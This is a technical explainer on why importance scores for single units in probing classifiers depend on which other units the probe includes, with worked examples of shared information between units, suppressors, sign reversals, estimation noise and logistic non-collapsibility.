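# How the choice of analysed units changes importance scores in probing classifiers

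## Probes, units and the three unit sets

A probing classifier, or probe, is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers use probes to learn what information a language model holds at some point in its computation, and often which layer or single component holds it. To locate the information, they usually look at the probe's coefficients, treating components with large coefficients as important for the property and those with coefficients near zero as unimportant. But a component's coefficient also depends on which other components the researcher fed to the probe.

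### Units, activations and labels

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, and the number at that position for a given input is the unit's activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a simple example. A unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer below. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. An activation function then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. A different input changes the three incoming values and therefore the activation, but the weights stay the same.

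In language models, "unit" covers both dimensions of the hidden state and feed-forward neurons. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for these models, passes on a hidden state, which consists of one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer also contains a feed-forward network, whose intermediate values are the feed-forward neurons. These neurons are better candidates for study one at a time. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to carry a meaning of their own. Nothing comparable ties a feature of the text to a single dimension of the hidden state.

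One example task is to decide whether a verb is in the past tense. A researcher collects a few thousand sentences, marks one verb in each, and labels it 1 for past tense ("the committee approved the plan") or 0 otherwise ("the committee approves the plan"). The researcher then runs every sentence through the network and records the activations at the verb. The result is a table with one row per verb, one column per unit and a final column of labels.

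The probe's only input is this table. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes f_l(x) for the representation of the text x that the original network f produces at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps that representation to the property z. Training g does not change f. An accurate probe therefore shows that the activations contain information about tense in a form a simple classifier can extract. Belinkov stresses that this does not establish whether the network itself uses that information.

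### The linear probe and its coefficients

Most work on single units uses a linear probe, and for a yes-or-no property that usually means logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here x_j is the activation of unit j, w_j is its coefficient, b is a constant and d is the number of units in the probe. Training finds the values of b and w_j that make the observed labels most probable, often with a penalty on large coefficients.

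The sum inside the brackets is the log-odds of the past tense. If x_j rises by 1 and the other inputs stay fixed, the log-odds rise by w_j and the odds are multiplied by e^(w_j). Suppose a probe has one input, b = 0 and w = 1.2. An activation of +1 gives a probability of 0.77 for the past tense, and −1 gives 0.23. With w = 0.1, the same two activations give 0.52 and 0.48, so the unit hardly changes the prediction.

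This is why authors read the size of w_j as importance. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) chose a linear probe for their "linguistic correlation analysis" because they could use its weights to measure each unit's importance. They sort units by absolute weight, since the sign only gives the direction. For example, one unit in their study takes high positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past forms such as "misappropriated". Its coefficient in a probe for the past tense would be negative, even though the unit separates the two groups well.

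Later papers still interpret probe weights this way. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) call the weights a "proxy" for each neuron's importance. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which probes for sycophancy (a model's tendency to go along with the user's opinion), equates a larger absolute weight with a stronger signal.

An importance score is any number a researcher uses to rank units for a property. The absolute coefficient is one such score. Gurnee and colleagues list two others in common use: the difference between a unit's mean activation in the two classes, and the mutual information between the unit and the labels. A researcher can compute both for a unit without looking at any other unit.

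Raw coefficients are a flawed measure of importance whichever units are chosen, because they depend on the scale of the activations. Suppose one unit has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a coefficient of 60, and another has a standard deviation of 5 and a coefficient of 0.3. Judged by its coefficient, the first looks 200 times as important. But a change of one standard deviation shifts the log-odds by 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 for the first unit and by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the second.

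scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a widely used Python library, has a real case from outside neural networks. A linear model predicts the logarithm of hourly wages from survey data. The raw coefficients are −0.117 for not belonging to a union, 0.055 for a year of education and −0.031 for a year of age. After multiplication by each variable's standard deviation the sizes come to about 0.05, 0.14 and 0.36, and the order has turned upside down.

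The usual remedy is to standardise each unit before fitting by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each coefficient then gives the change in log-odds for a one-standard-deviation increase in that unit's activation. The worked examples from here on use standardised units unless otherwise stated.

### One unit, three unit sets

After fixing a unit j, the verbs and the labels, the researcher still has to choose which columns of the table go into the probe. These columns are the unit set. Most of the literature uses one of three unit sets.

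- **The unit alone.** The probe is sigmoid(b + w_j x_j), and w_j is the single-unit coefficient. To rank units this way, the researcher fits a separate probe for each of them.
- **Its layer.** The sum runs over all units of the layer that contains j. In BERT-base, an older and much-studied language model, the hidden state of a layer has 768 dimensions.
- **The whole model.** The sum runs over the units of all layers. BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 of them, counting the embedding layer at the bottom. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, gave a single probe the features of all feed-forward neurons, 34 layers of 10,240 each, or 348,160 inputs.

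In the second and third cases, w_j is a joint coefficient, so its meaning changes even though column j is identical in all three tables. The scikit-learn documentation distinguishes marginal from conditional dependence. A single-unit coefficient is marginal because it compares verbs with high and low x_j while all other activations vary freely. A joint coefficient is conditional because it describes what happens when x_j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Terms in the probing literature can obscure this distinction. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits a whole-model probe for hallucination and describes each weight as the neuron's "marginal contribution" to the log-odds. This evidently means the contribution of one extra unit of input, but in the statistical sense the weight is conditional on every other neuron in the probe.

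Published studies differ widely in the unit set they use. Gurnee and colleagues train separate probes on each layer and allow each probe at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 has a single input. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also analyse layers separately, ranking the 768 dimensions within each of layers 2, 7 and 12 of a multilingual BERT. Durrani and colleagues train one classifier on all layers joined into a single input.

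A third group of scores is computed for each unit separately, without a probe. Antverg and Belinkov propose one called Probeless, which for a two-valued property is the absolute difference between the class means. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares the absolute weights of joint probes with Probeless and with another score of this kind, which measures how often a unit's high activations coincide with the property.

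Probeless and the single-unit coefficient are closely related. Suppose half the verbs are in the past tense and a unit's activations follow a normal distribution in each group, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same variance s². With unlimited data and no penalty, the single-unit coefficient is D/s², where D = μ₁ − μ₀. A standardised unit has total variance 1 = s² + D²/4, so its coefficient is D/(1 − D²/4). A difference of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.53, and a difference of 1 gives 1.33. The coefficient always increases with D, so the two scores rank such units in the same order. The rankings can differ if activations are far from normal or if the Probeless score is computed on raw activations.

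The choice of unit set can also change the conclusion about a whole layer. Durrani and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and others, who trained one classifier per layer on a transformer version of the language model ELMo. Layer 1 was best at predicting parts of speech, with layers 2 and 3 close behind. In the single classifier over all layers, most of the top-ranked units came from layer 1. Durrani and colleagues regard this as the sharper analysis because it compares all layers on equal terms. Even so, layers 2 and 3 each hold nearly as much information about parts of speech as layer 1 when a probe is trained on one layer alone.

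Accuracy offers little guidance on which unit set to prefer, because probes that predict almost equally well can distribute their coefficients over very different units. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares linear probes on one layer, four-fifths of the way through the network, with linear probes on all layers joined together, and finds that they perform about equally well on its Guard data. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares a probe that has a separate weight for every unit in every layer with one whose inputs are averages across layers. The separate weights raise the score by two to four percentage points when the input includes context, but without context the scores differ by about a point in either direction.

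### Value, sign and rank

"The unit's importance changed" can mean several things. The table gives invented coefficients for three standardised units from the same layer. The number in brackets is each coefficient's rank by absolute value among these three.

| Unit | Alone | With its layer | With the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 (1) | 0.60 (1) | 0.05 (3) |
| B | 0.90 (2) | 0.45 (2) | 0.30 (1) |
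| C | 0.50 (3) | 0.20 (3) | −0.25 (2) |

Between the first column and the second, all the values fall by half or more, but their signs and ranking stay the same, so a researcher who only wants a ranking would not notice. In the last column, B's value falls again, but B moves up to first place because A's value falls further. A keeps its sign and drops to last place. C changes sign, and its absolute value rises slightly.

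A change in the value of w_j matters to anyone who reads it as an effect on the log-odds. If the sign changes, a unit that looked like evidence for the past tense now looks like evidence against it. In the wage model, for example, the coefficient of age is negative once education, experience and the other variables are included, although wages rise with age in scikit-learn's plot of the two. A sign change does not affect a ranking by |w_j|, but it can change which units some selection rules keep. Gao and colleagues keep only neurons with positive weights, so they would drop a unit whose coefficient turned negative, however large its magnitude. Cavus and colleagues would retain it because they keep every neuron with a non-zero weight.

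Rank needs the most care, because a unit's rank can change even when its coefficient does not. A unit ranked fortieth is in the top 6 per cent of 768 units, but in roughly the top hundredth of 1 per cent of 348,160. A unit that is fortieth in its layer may well rank in the hundreds across the whole model, because it is then compared with units from 33 other layers. Cut-offs have the same problem. *A Few Bad Neurons* selects the highest-weighted units across all its chosen layers together, rather than a fixed share from each, so a layer can supply many units or hardly any. A fair comparison of ranks between two unit sets uses only the units that both contain, as the table does.

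These changes don't always occur. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports the first five weights for layer 20 from probes on three different groups of layers and finds them very similar. Five weights are a small sample, and every probe took all of layer 20 as input, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of adding or removing units within that layer. Still, adding layers can leave a coefficient more or less unchanged, and any account of why coefficients change should also cover the cases where they don't.

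Unit A is the harder case. One researcher probes it alone, gets a score of 1.33 and puts it at the top of a list of tense units. Another fits the whole-model probe to the same verbs, labels and activations, gets 0.05 and leaves the unit out. Both calculations are correct, but one score may still be wrong about the unit, or the two may measure different things.

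## Shared information and noise cancelling between units

Unit A can lose almost all of its score even if neither probe contains a mistake, because its activations are correlated with those of other units. The mechanism is easiest to see in least squares, because a few correlations determine every coefficient.

### How correlations determine the coefficients

A least-squares probe drops the sigmoid and predicts the label with the weighted sum. Training picks the coefficients that minimise the average squared error. If there is no penalty, the supply of labelled verbs is unlimited, and the researcher standardises the label along with the units, the coefficient of a unit probed alone is r_j, its correlation with the label. In a data set with equal numbers of past and other verbs, r_j is half the difference D between the class means. So a unit with r_j = 0.5 has D = 1, which corresponds to unit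 A's logistic coefficient of 1.33.

Now take two units with correlation ρ between them and joint coefficients β₁ and β₂. At the smallest possible error, the probe's remaining mistakes are uncorrelated with both units, because otherwise a small change in a coefficient would reduce the error further. That gives two equations:

r₁ = β₁ + ρβ₂

r₂ = ρβ₁ + β₂

Substituting β₂ = r₂ − ρβ₁ into the first equation gives

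β₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²).

With more units, the equations keep the form Rβ = r, where R is the matrix of correlations between units and r lists each unit's correlation with the label. The share of the label's variance that the probe explains is the sum of r_jβ_j over all units. Shimono (2026) collects these classical results in *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube*.

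In the two-unit formula, the joint coefficient β₁ is the slope of the label on the part of unit 1 that unit 2 does not predict. The least-squares prediction of unit 1 from unit 2 is ρx₂, which leaves the residual x₁ − ρx₂. This residual has variance 1 − ρ² and covariance r₁ − ρr₂ with the label, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives β₁. The same holds for any number of units, with "unit 2" replaced by all the other units in the probe.

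For a given set of units, logistic regression and least squares give coefficients with the same signs and ratios if the activations in each class are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations in both classes. The logistic coefficients are then the least-squares coefficients multiplied by a single positive factor.

### A unit that changes sign

This example uses new numbers for B and C. Units A and B share a layer, and C lies in another. The correlation with the label is 0.5 for both A and B, and 0.6 for C. A correlates at 0.8 with both B and C, which correlate at 0.6 with each other.

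| Units in the probe | A | B | C | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | | | 0.25 |
| A and B (the layer) | 0.28 | 0.28 | | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.06 | | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| B and C | | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| A, B and C (the whole set) | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

For the layer, the two-unit formula gives each unit a coefficient of (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.1 / 0.36 = 0.28. A and B predict the label equally well and carry largely the same information, so they share the credit equally. Together they explain 28 per cent of the label's variance, only slightly more than the 25 per cent that either explains alone.

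A's weight in the whole set depends on the part of A that B and C cannot linearly predict. B and C have the same correlation with A, so they get the same weight w in this prediction, and 0.8 = w + 0.6w gives w = 0.5. The average of B and C is therefore the best linear prediction of A, and it accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 per cent of A's variance. The leftover part, A − 0.5B − 0.5C, has variance 0.2, and its covariance with the label is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.05. A's weight is therefore −0.05 / 0.2 = −0.25.

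The remaining coefficients follow from Rβ = r, and all three can be checked against it:

- for A: −0.25 + 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.50
- for B: 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.59 = 0.50
- for C: 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 0.34 + 0.59 = 0.60

(The sums are exact with the unrounded values, 0.34375 and 0.59375.)

The minus sign arises because A's correlation with the label is 0.50, slightly below the 0.55 expected from its overlap with B and C. Across all verbs, a higher activation of A goes with a higher chance of the past tense, but among verbs with the same activations of B and C, it goes with a slightly lower chance.

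A's sign reverses only when B and C are both added. Adding B alone leaves A at 0.28, and adding C alone leaves it at 0.06, so anyone who checks A against other units one at a time would wrongly conclude that its sign is stable.

A coefficient of −0.25 also makes A look more important than it is. It describes a rise of one standard deviation in A while B and C stay fixed, but A's standard deviation is then only √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Few verbs in the data match in B and C but differ by a full standard deviation in A. Removing A from the set lowers the explained variance by about one percentage point, from 0.403 to 0.391, although A alone explains 25 per cent. Removing B lowers it by about 4 points, and removing C by about 12.5. These three losses add up to about 18 of the 40 points that the probe explains, so more than half of the explained variance does not depend on any single unit.

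### When a coefficient stays the same

The omitted-variable formula connects a unit's coefficients in two unit sets, one inside the other:

coefficient of j in the small set = coefficient of j in the large set + Σ_k δ_kj β_k.

The sum runs over the added units k. β_k is the coefficient of k in the large set, and δ_kj is the weight of unit j in the best linear prediction of k from the small set. If the small set is A alone, the weights δ are A's correlations with B and C, and 0.50 = −0.25 + 0.8 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.59. A's single-unit coefficient therefore includes what B and C contribute to the label, to the extent that A is correlated with them.

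Economists call this sum omitted-variable bias. The name suits their usual problem, where the larger regression represents the true causes and leaving one out gives a wrong answer. A probe does not represent the true causes, because the network did not compute the label as a weighted sum of the units the researcher chose. The single-unit coefficient is therefore no more biased than the joint one.

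The formula also shows when adding a unit changes nothing: either δ_kj or β_k has to be zero. (With several added units, the terms can also cancel.)

δ_kj is zero if the added unit is uncorrelated with every unit already in the probe. It can also be zero if the units are clearly correlated. When C joins the layer, B's coefficient only moves from 0.28 to 0.34, even though B and C have a correlation of 0.6. Nearly all of that correlation is what their links with A would produce anyway, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the correlation between B and C were exactly 0.64, B's coefficient would not move at all.

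β_k is zero if the added unit has nothing to offer beyond the units already there. Suppose unit 1 has r₁ = 0.5, and unit 2 is a noisier copy of it with ρ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In the joint probe unit 1 keeps its 0.50 and unit 2 falls to zero. Shimono gives the general condition: if every other predictor's correlation with the outcome equals its correlation with predictor i times r_i, the others do not improve the linear prediction.

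Stable coefficients are therefore weak evidence that the added units hold different information. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, for instance, the layer-20 weights could be similar because the other layers hold separate information or because they hold noisier copies of the information in layer 20.

Adding a unit that is uncorrelated with unit 1 can still change unit 1's coefficient through another unit that is correlated with both. Suppose units 1 and 2 each have r = 0.5 with the label and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, which gives each a joint coefficient of 0.33. Now suppose we add unit 3, which also has r = 0.5 with the label and is uncorrelated with unit 1 but has a correlation of 0.5 with unit 2. The coefficients become 0.50, 0 and 0.50. Unit 1's coefficient returns to its single-unit value, and unit 2's falls to zero because units 1 and 3 together account for all of unit 2's correlation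 with the label.

### Suppressors

So far, adding units has mostly taken credit away from units that overlap. It can also raise a coefficient above its single-unit value. Suppose unit S responds to the past tense but also to how common the verb is, and unit N responds only to how common the verb is. In this data set common and rare verbs are equally often in the past tense, so N has no correlation with the label. Let r_S = 0.6, r_N = 0 and ρ = 0.6. Then

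β_S = (0.6 − 0.6 × 0) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.94

β_N = (0 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.56

and the explained variance rises from 0.36 for S alone to 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.56.

S is the sum of 0.6 times the label, 0.6 times N, and noise unrelated to either. Subtracting 0.6N from S removes the part that depends on how common the verb is and keeps the part that depends on tense. The variance falls from 1 to 0.64, and the correlation with the label rises from 0.6 to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, which is about 0.56 when squared.

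N is a suppressor. A researcher who ranks units by single-unit coefficients would put N last and might drop it before fitting anything else. The joint probe would then explain 20 percentage points less of the variance. A single-unit score of zero means that N alone carries no linear information about the label, but N could still be useful alongside S.

The joint coefficient can mislead in the other direction. N has nothing to do with tense, but its coefficient of −0.56 could be mistaken for evidence that it encodes the present tense. Haufe and others devised a transformation of the weights that distinguishes such units from those that carry the label's signal. Similar cases likely exist in language models, such as the "social security" neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, which are weak alone but accurate together.

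In Shimono's baseball example, which covers 31 seasons of Japan's six-team Central League, a team's final rank (1 for the champion) had a correlation of −0.42 with runs scored and 0.47 with runs allowed. Alone, these variables explain 17 and 22 per cent of the variance in rank. Together they explain 69 per cent, and their standardised coefficients grow to −0.75 and 0.79. Runs scored and runs allowed have a correlation of 0.42 with each other, so they share some variation that does little to predict who wins. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared part. Each variable here is informative alone and also cancels noise in the other.

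Statisticians have never agreed on one definition of suppression. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), who describe a Python package for these cases, list competing definitions going back to Horst in 1941. They also describe how Friedman and Wall (2005) put the definitions on one scale by holding each predictor's correlation with the outcome fixed and varying the correlation between the two predictors. The table shows this for a strong unit (r = 0.6 with the outcome) and a weak one (r = 0.3).

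| ρ | Strong unit | Weak unit | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | −0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | −1.26 | 0.66 |

As ρ rises from zero, the weak unit's coefficient shrinks, reaching zero at ρ = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, where the weak unit behaves like a noisier copy of the strong one. Beyond that point the coefficient turns negative and the explained variance climbs again. At ρ = 0.9 the two units are nearly the same, but together they explain more variance than two uncorrelated units would, because the small difference between them follows the label closely. The strong unit's standardised coefficient is then 1.74, which is possible because standardised coefficients, unlike correlations, can exceed 1.

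### How little correlation a sign change needs

The turning point in the table applies to any two units that correlate positively with the label. The weaker unit's weight changes sign when ρ exceeds that unit's correlation with the label divided by the stronger unit's. If the weaker unit is very weak, a small ρ is enough to change the sign.

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, encountered this effect in real data. They trained probes to recognise "up" and then examined what lowers the probe's output for phrases such as "pick up". Their predictors were the phrase's frequency and its predictability (how often "up" follows that verb) rather than units, but the arithmetic is the same. In one test, on the decoder of the speech-recognition model Whisper, frequency had a coefficient of −0.09 without predictability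 in the regression and +0.05 with it. The correlation between the two predictors was only 0.31, but any correlation above 0.17 would have reversed the sign, because frequency's own correlation with the output was so close to zero (−0.02, against −0.13 for predictability).

The evidence for a reversal is modest. The 95 per cent interval for the positive coefficient runs from −0.11 to 0.22, so the safest interpretation is that a weak negative coefficient disappeared once predictability was included. Three of Houghton and colleagues' ten comparisons exceeded the threshold, but they attribute only this one to suppression. In the other two, the coefficient of frequency had the same sign with and without predictability.

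Research on sign reversals in regression is older than probing. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) traces it to Leamer, who in 1975 derived a condition that must hold before removing one variable can reverse another's sign. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) gives a sufficient condition for a sign to stay the same when variables are added. In a regression that starts with one unit, that unit's sign cannot change if the product of two multiple correlations is smaller than the size of the unit's own correlation with the label. The two multiple correlations measure how well the added units jointly predict the original unit and how well they jointly predict the label.

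The condition separates the cases in the A, B and C example exactly. The product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for B and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for C. Both are below A's 0.50, so neither unit alone can reverse A's sign. For B and C together, the product is 0.89 × 0.625 = 0.56, which exceeds 0.50, so the condition no longer guarantees A's sign. The condition works because the numerator of A's joint coefficient is r_A minus a covariance that can never exceed the product. A whole-model probe adds thousands of units, which may jointly predict both a given unit and the label very well, so few units will meet the condition.

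### Estimation noise

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data. A's true coefficient in the whole set is −0.25, and more verbs would not bring it back to 0.50. With a finite sample, each estimated coefficient also has a random error, and correlation between units makes the typical error larger.

The variance inflation factor measures this effect:

VIF_j = 1 / (1 − R_j²),

where R_j² is the share of unit j's variance that the other units predict. For A that share is 0 alone, 0.64 with its layer and 0.8 with the whole set, which gives factors of 1, 2.8 and 5. The standard error, the typical size of the random miss, is roughly √(VIF_j × (1 − explained variance) / n) for n verbs.

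| A's coefficient | True value | VIF | Standard error, n = 100 | Standard error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.50 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| With its layer | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| With the whole set | −0.25 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

With 2,000 verbs, A's joint coefficient of −0.25 is more than six standard errors below zero, so noise does not explain its sign. With 100 verbs, it is only 1.4 standard errors below zero, and about 7 per cent of such samples would give A a positive coefficient. A researcher can tell the two situations apart by refitting both probes on resampled verbs. If A's coefficient stays near 0.50 alone and near −0.25 in the whole set, the change comes from which units the probe includes. If the joint coefficient varies widely between samples, there is too little data to determine its sign.

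The factor depends only on the correlations between units, so it stays at 5 for A whatever the label is. If the three units stay the same but A's correlation with the label rises from 0.50 to 0.60, A's joint coefficient goes from −0.25 to +0.25. A high factor is therefore a sign of imprecision and of sensitivity to small differences in r_j, but it doesn't show which way a coefficient will move. Houghton and colleagues point out that suppression can occur even when the factor is low. It was 1.10 in the comparison where their coefficient changed sign.

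In the extreme case, the probe contains the same unit twice, so R_j² is 1 and the factor is infinite. Any two coefficients with the same sum then give the same predictions (for a sum of 0.5, they could be 0.25 and 0.25, or 3 and −2.5), so least squares has no unique solution. A probe with more units than labelled verbs also has no unique solution, unless a penalty selects one.

### Information that no linear probe uses

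A linear probe can use a suppressor even though it scores zero alone, but some units that completely determine the label score zero both alone and together. Suppose two units independently take the values −1 and +1, and a verb is in the past tense exactly when the two values differ (the exclusive-or function). Half the verbs are in the past tense at either value of either unit. Both correlations with the label are therefore zero and so is ρ, which makes both joint coefficients zero. The trained probe gives every verb the same prediction, and logistic regression does no better. A threshold picked by hand on the sum of the two units can get three of the four combinations right, but training on either loss gives both units a coefficient of zero.

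If a later unit multiplies these two values, a linear probe on that unit alone predicts the tense perfectly. A whole-model probe would then put all its weight on the later unit and none on the two units whose values it multiplies.

Correlations cannot describe such cases, so researchers turn to mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another and includes non-linear relations. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources give about a target into parts. Redundant information is available from either source. Unique information is available from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both in combination. For two units and a label Y the parts satisfy

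I(1; Y) = redundant + unique₁

I(2; Y) = redundant + unique₂

I(1, 2; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic.

In the exclusive-or example, each unit alone gives zero bits of information about the label, and the two together give one bit, all of it synergistic. For the suppressor, suppose the label and the activations are jointly normal, so that the information is −½ log₂(1 − explained variance). Then S alone gives 0.322 bits, N alone gives none, and the two together give 0.596. If no part of the information can be negative, N has neither unique nor redundant information, and the extra 0.274 bits are synergistic. Noise cancelling is therefore a form of synergy that linear probes capture well.

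The equations also describe how a unit's score changes as the unit set grows. Alone, unit 1 provides its unique and redundant information. Added to a probe that already has unit 2, it contributes I(1, 2; Y) − I(2; Y), which is its unique and synergistic information. The second score minus the first is the synergistic information minus the redundant information. This difference is an older measure called interaction information, and Williams and Beer show that it is a poor guide because the two parts can cancel. In one of their examples, two sources have half a bit of redundant and half a bit of synergistic information, so the interaction information is zero. A unit that contributes the same amount of information alone and alongside other units may therefore still overlap heavily with them.

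The three equations don't determine the four unknown parts. For A and B, again with normal variables, each gives 0.208 bits and both together give 0.235. Redundant information therefore exceeds synergistic information by about 0.18 bits, but the redundant part could be anything from 0.18 to 0.21 bits, and the synergistic part anything from 0 to 0.03. Fixing a value requires a definition of redundancy that ordinary information theory doesn't supply.

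Williams and Beer proposed I_min. For each value of the label, it takes the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that value, then averages over the values. A and B have identical relations to the label, so I_min counts all of A's 0.208 bits as redundant and leaves A with no unique information.

Critics objected to I_min almost at once. Suppose unit 1 shows whether a verb is past or present, unit 2 shows whether it is singular or plural, the two are independent, and the target is the combination of both. Each unit gives one bit about each of the four combinations, so I_min reports one bit of redundant information, even though one unit's bit is about tense and the other's is about number. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) recount this objection in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* and count at least 19 approaches proposed since 2010, with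 no consensus on the best.

A better formula may not end the dispute, because some of the properties people want from a measure contradict each other. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no measure can have all of the following:

- No part is ever negative.
- The parts stay the same when someone merely renames the values of a variable.
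- Shared information about tense and number together equals shared information about tense plus shared information about number once the tense is known.

Each of these directly extends a rule that ordinary mutual information obeys. Any value for the redundancy between two units therefore depends on which rule the chosen measure does not satisfy.

The calculation also becomes impossible for realistic unit sets, such as the 768 units in a single layer of BERT-base. Two units give four parts and three give 18. For eight units and a label, nine variables in total, Williams and Beer put the number of parts at more than 5 × 10²².

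## Why logistic coefficients change even when units are uncorrelated

In least squares, adding a unit that is uncorrelated with every unit already in the probe does not change their coefficients. But in logistic regression, which most probing studies use, adding a unit that helps to predict the label usually makes the other coefficients grow, even when the new unit is independent of the other units. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility.

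### The same coefficient with and without an independent unit

Suppose unit x is either 0 or 1, and unit z is −2 or +2 with equal chance, whatever the value of x. The log-odds of the past tense are x + z. The table gives the probability of the past tense for each combination.

| | z = −2 | z = +2 | Average over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| x = 1 | 0.269 | 0.953 | 0.611 |
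| Difference in log-odds | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |

A probe with both units gives x a coefficient of 1. A probe with x alone can only fit the averages in the last column, where the log-odds rise from 0 to ln(0.611 / 0.389) = 0.45. More data would not remove this difference, because both values are exact.

The gap arises because we average probabilities, while the coefficient is a difference in log-odds. The sigmoid curve is steep around 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1. Most verbs in the two middle columns lie on the flatter parts, where adding one unit of log-odds raises the probability by only 0.150 (at z = −2) or 0.072 (at z = +2). The mean of these rises is 0.111. Around a probability of 0.5, a rise of 0.111 requires only 0.45 units of log-odds.

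The gap can be much larger. In *Making apples from oranges*, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) construct a case in which one input multiplies the odds by 10 (a coefficient of 2.30) at every value of a second, independent input, but by only about 1.6 (a coefficient of 0.47) when the second input is left out. They argue that each set of inputs defines a different quantity, so neither coefficient is a poor estimate of the other.

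Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains the effect with a hidden score. Suppose a verb is in the past tense whenever β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε is above zero, where ε is random noise. Logistic regression always assigns this noise a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. When x₂ is missing from the probe, its contribution joins the noise, whose real variance rises to 3.29 + β₂²var(x₂). The regression still treats it as 3.29, so it has to shrink the whole scale. For uncorrelated inputs the coefficient of x₁ becomes approximately

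b₁ = β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂²var(x₂))).

A logistic coefficient therefore expresses a unit's effect relative to the uncertainty that the other inputs leave. Mood tested the formula on 1,000 simulated data sets with two independent, normally distributed inputs and a true β₁ of 1. With x₂ left out, the average estimate was 0.95 when β₂ was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2, while the formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67. The formula is less accurate for the example with x and z, where it also gives 0.67 but the exact answer is 0.45. The omitted z contributes a variance of 4, as x₂ does when β₂ is 2, but z takes two widely separated values instead of being normally distributed.

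Leaving out an independent unit pulls a remaining unit's coefficient towards zero but, as *Rothman diagrams* (2023) points out, never past it. Non-collapsibility alone causes a large change only if the remaining unit has a strong effect and the label's probability differs greatly between values of the missing unit. So if adding units to the probe shrinks a coefficient or changes its sign, the cause must be the unit's overlap with other units (or estimation noise or a penalty) rather than non-collapsibility.

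The scale of the coefficients can also change between data sets even when the analysed units stay the same. In simulated medical data, *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) holds a treatment's true coefficient at 1, but the estimated odds ratio rises over time because a variable left out of the regression varies less and less. Similarly, a single-unit coefficient could differ between news text and fiction only because the other tense units vary more in one of them.

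### Units that are independent within each class

Logistic coefficients do stay put under a different condition, which follows from Bayes' rule. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) uses the rule in this form:

odds of past given x and z = odds of past given x × p(z | x, past) / p(z | x, not past).

If x and z are independent among past-tense verbs, and also among the others, x drops out of the last ratio. Taking logarithms then gives one term that depends only on x and another that depends only on z. If each term is linear, as a linear probe requires, adding z to the probe adds the second term without changing the first, so x keeps its single-unit coefficient.

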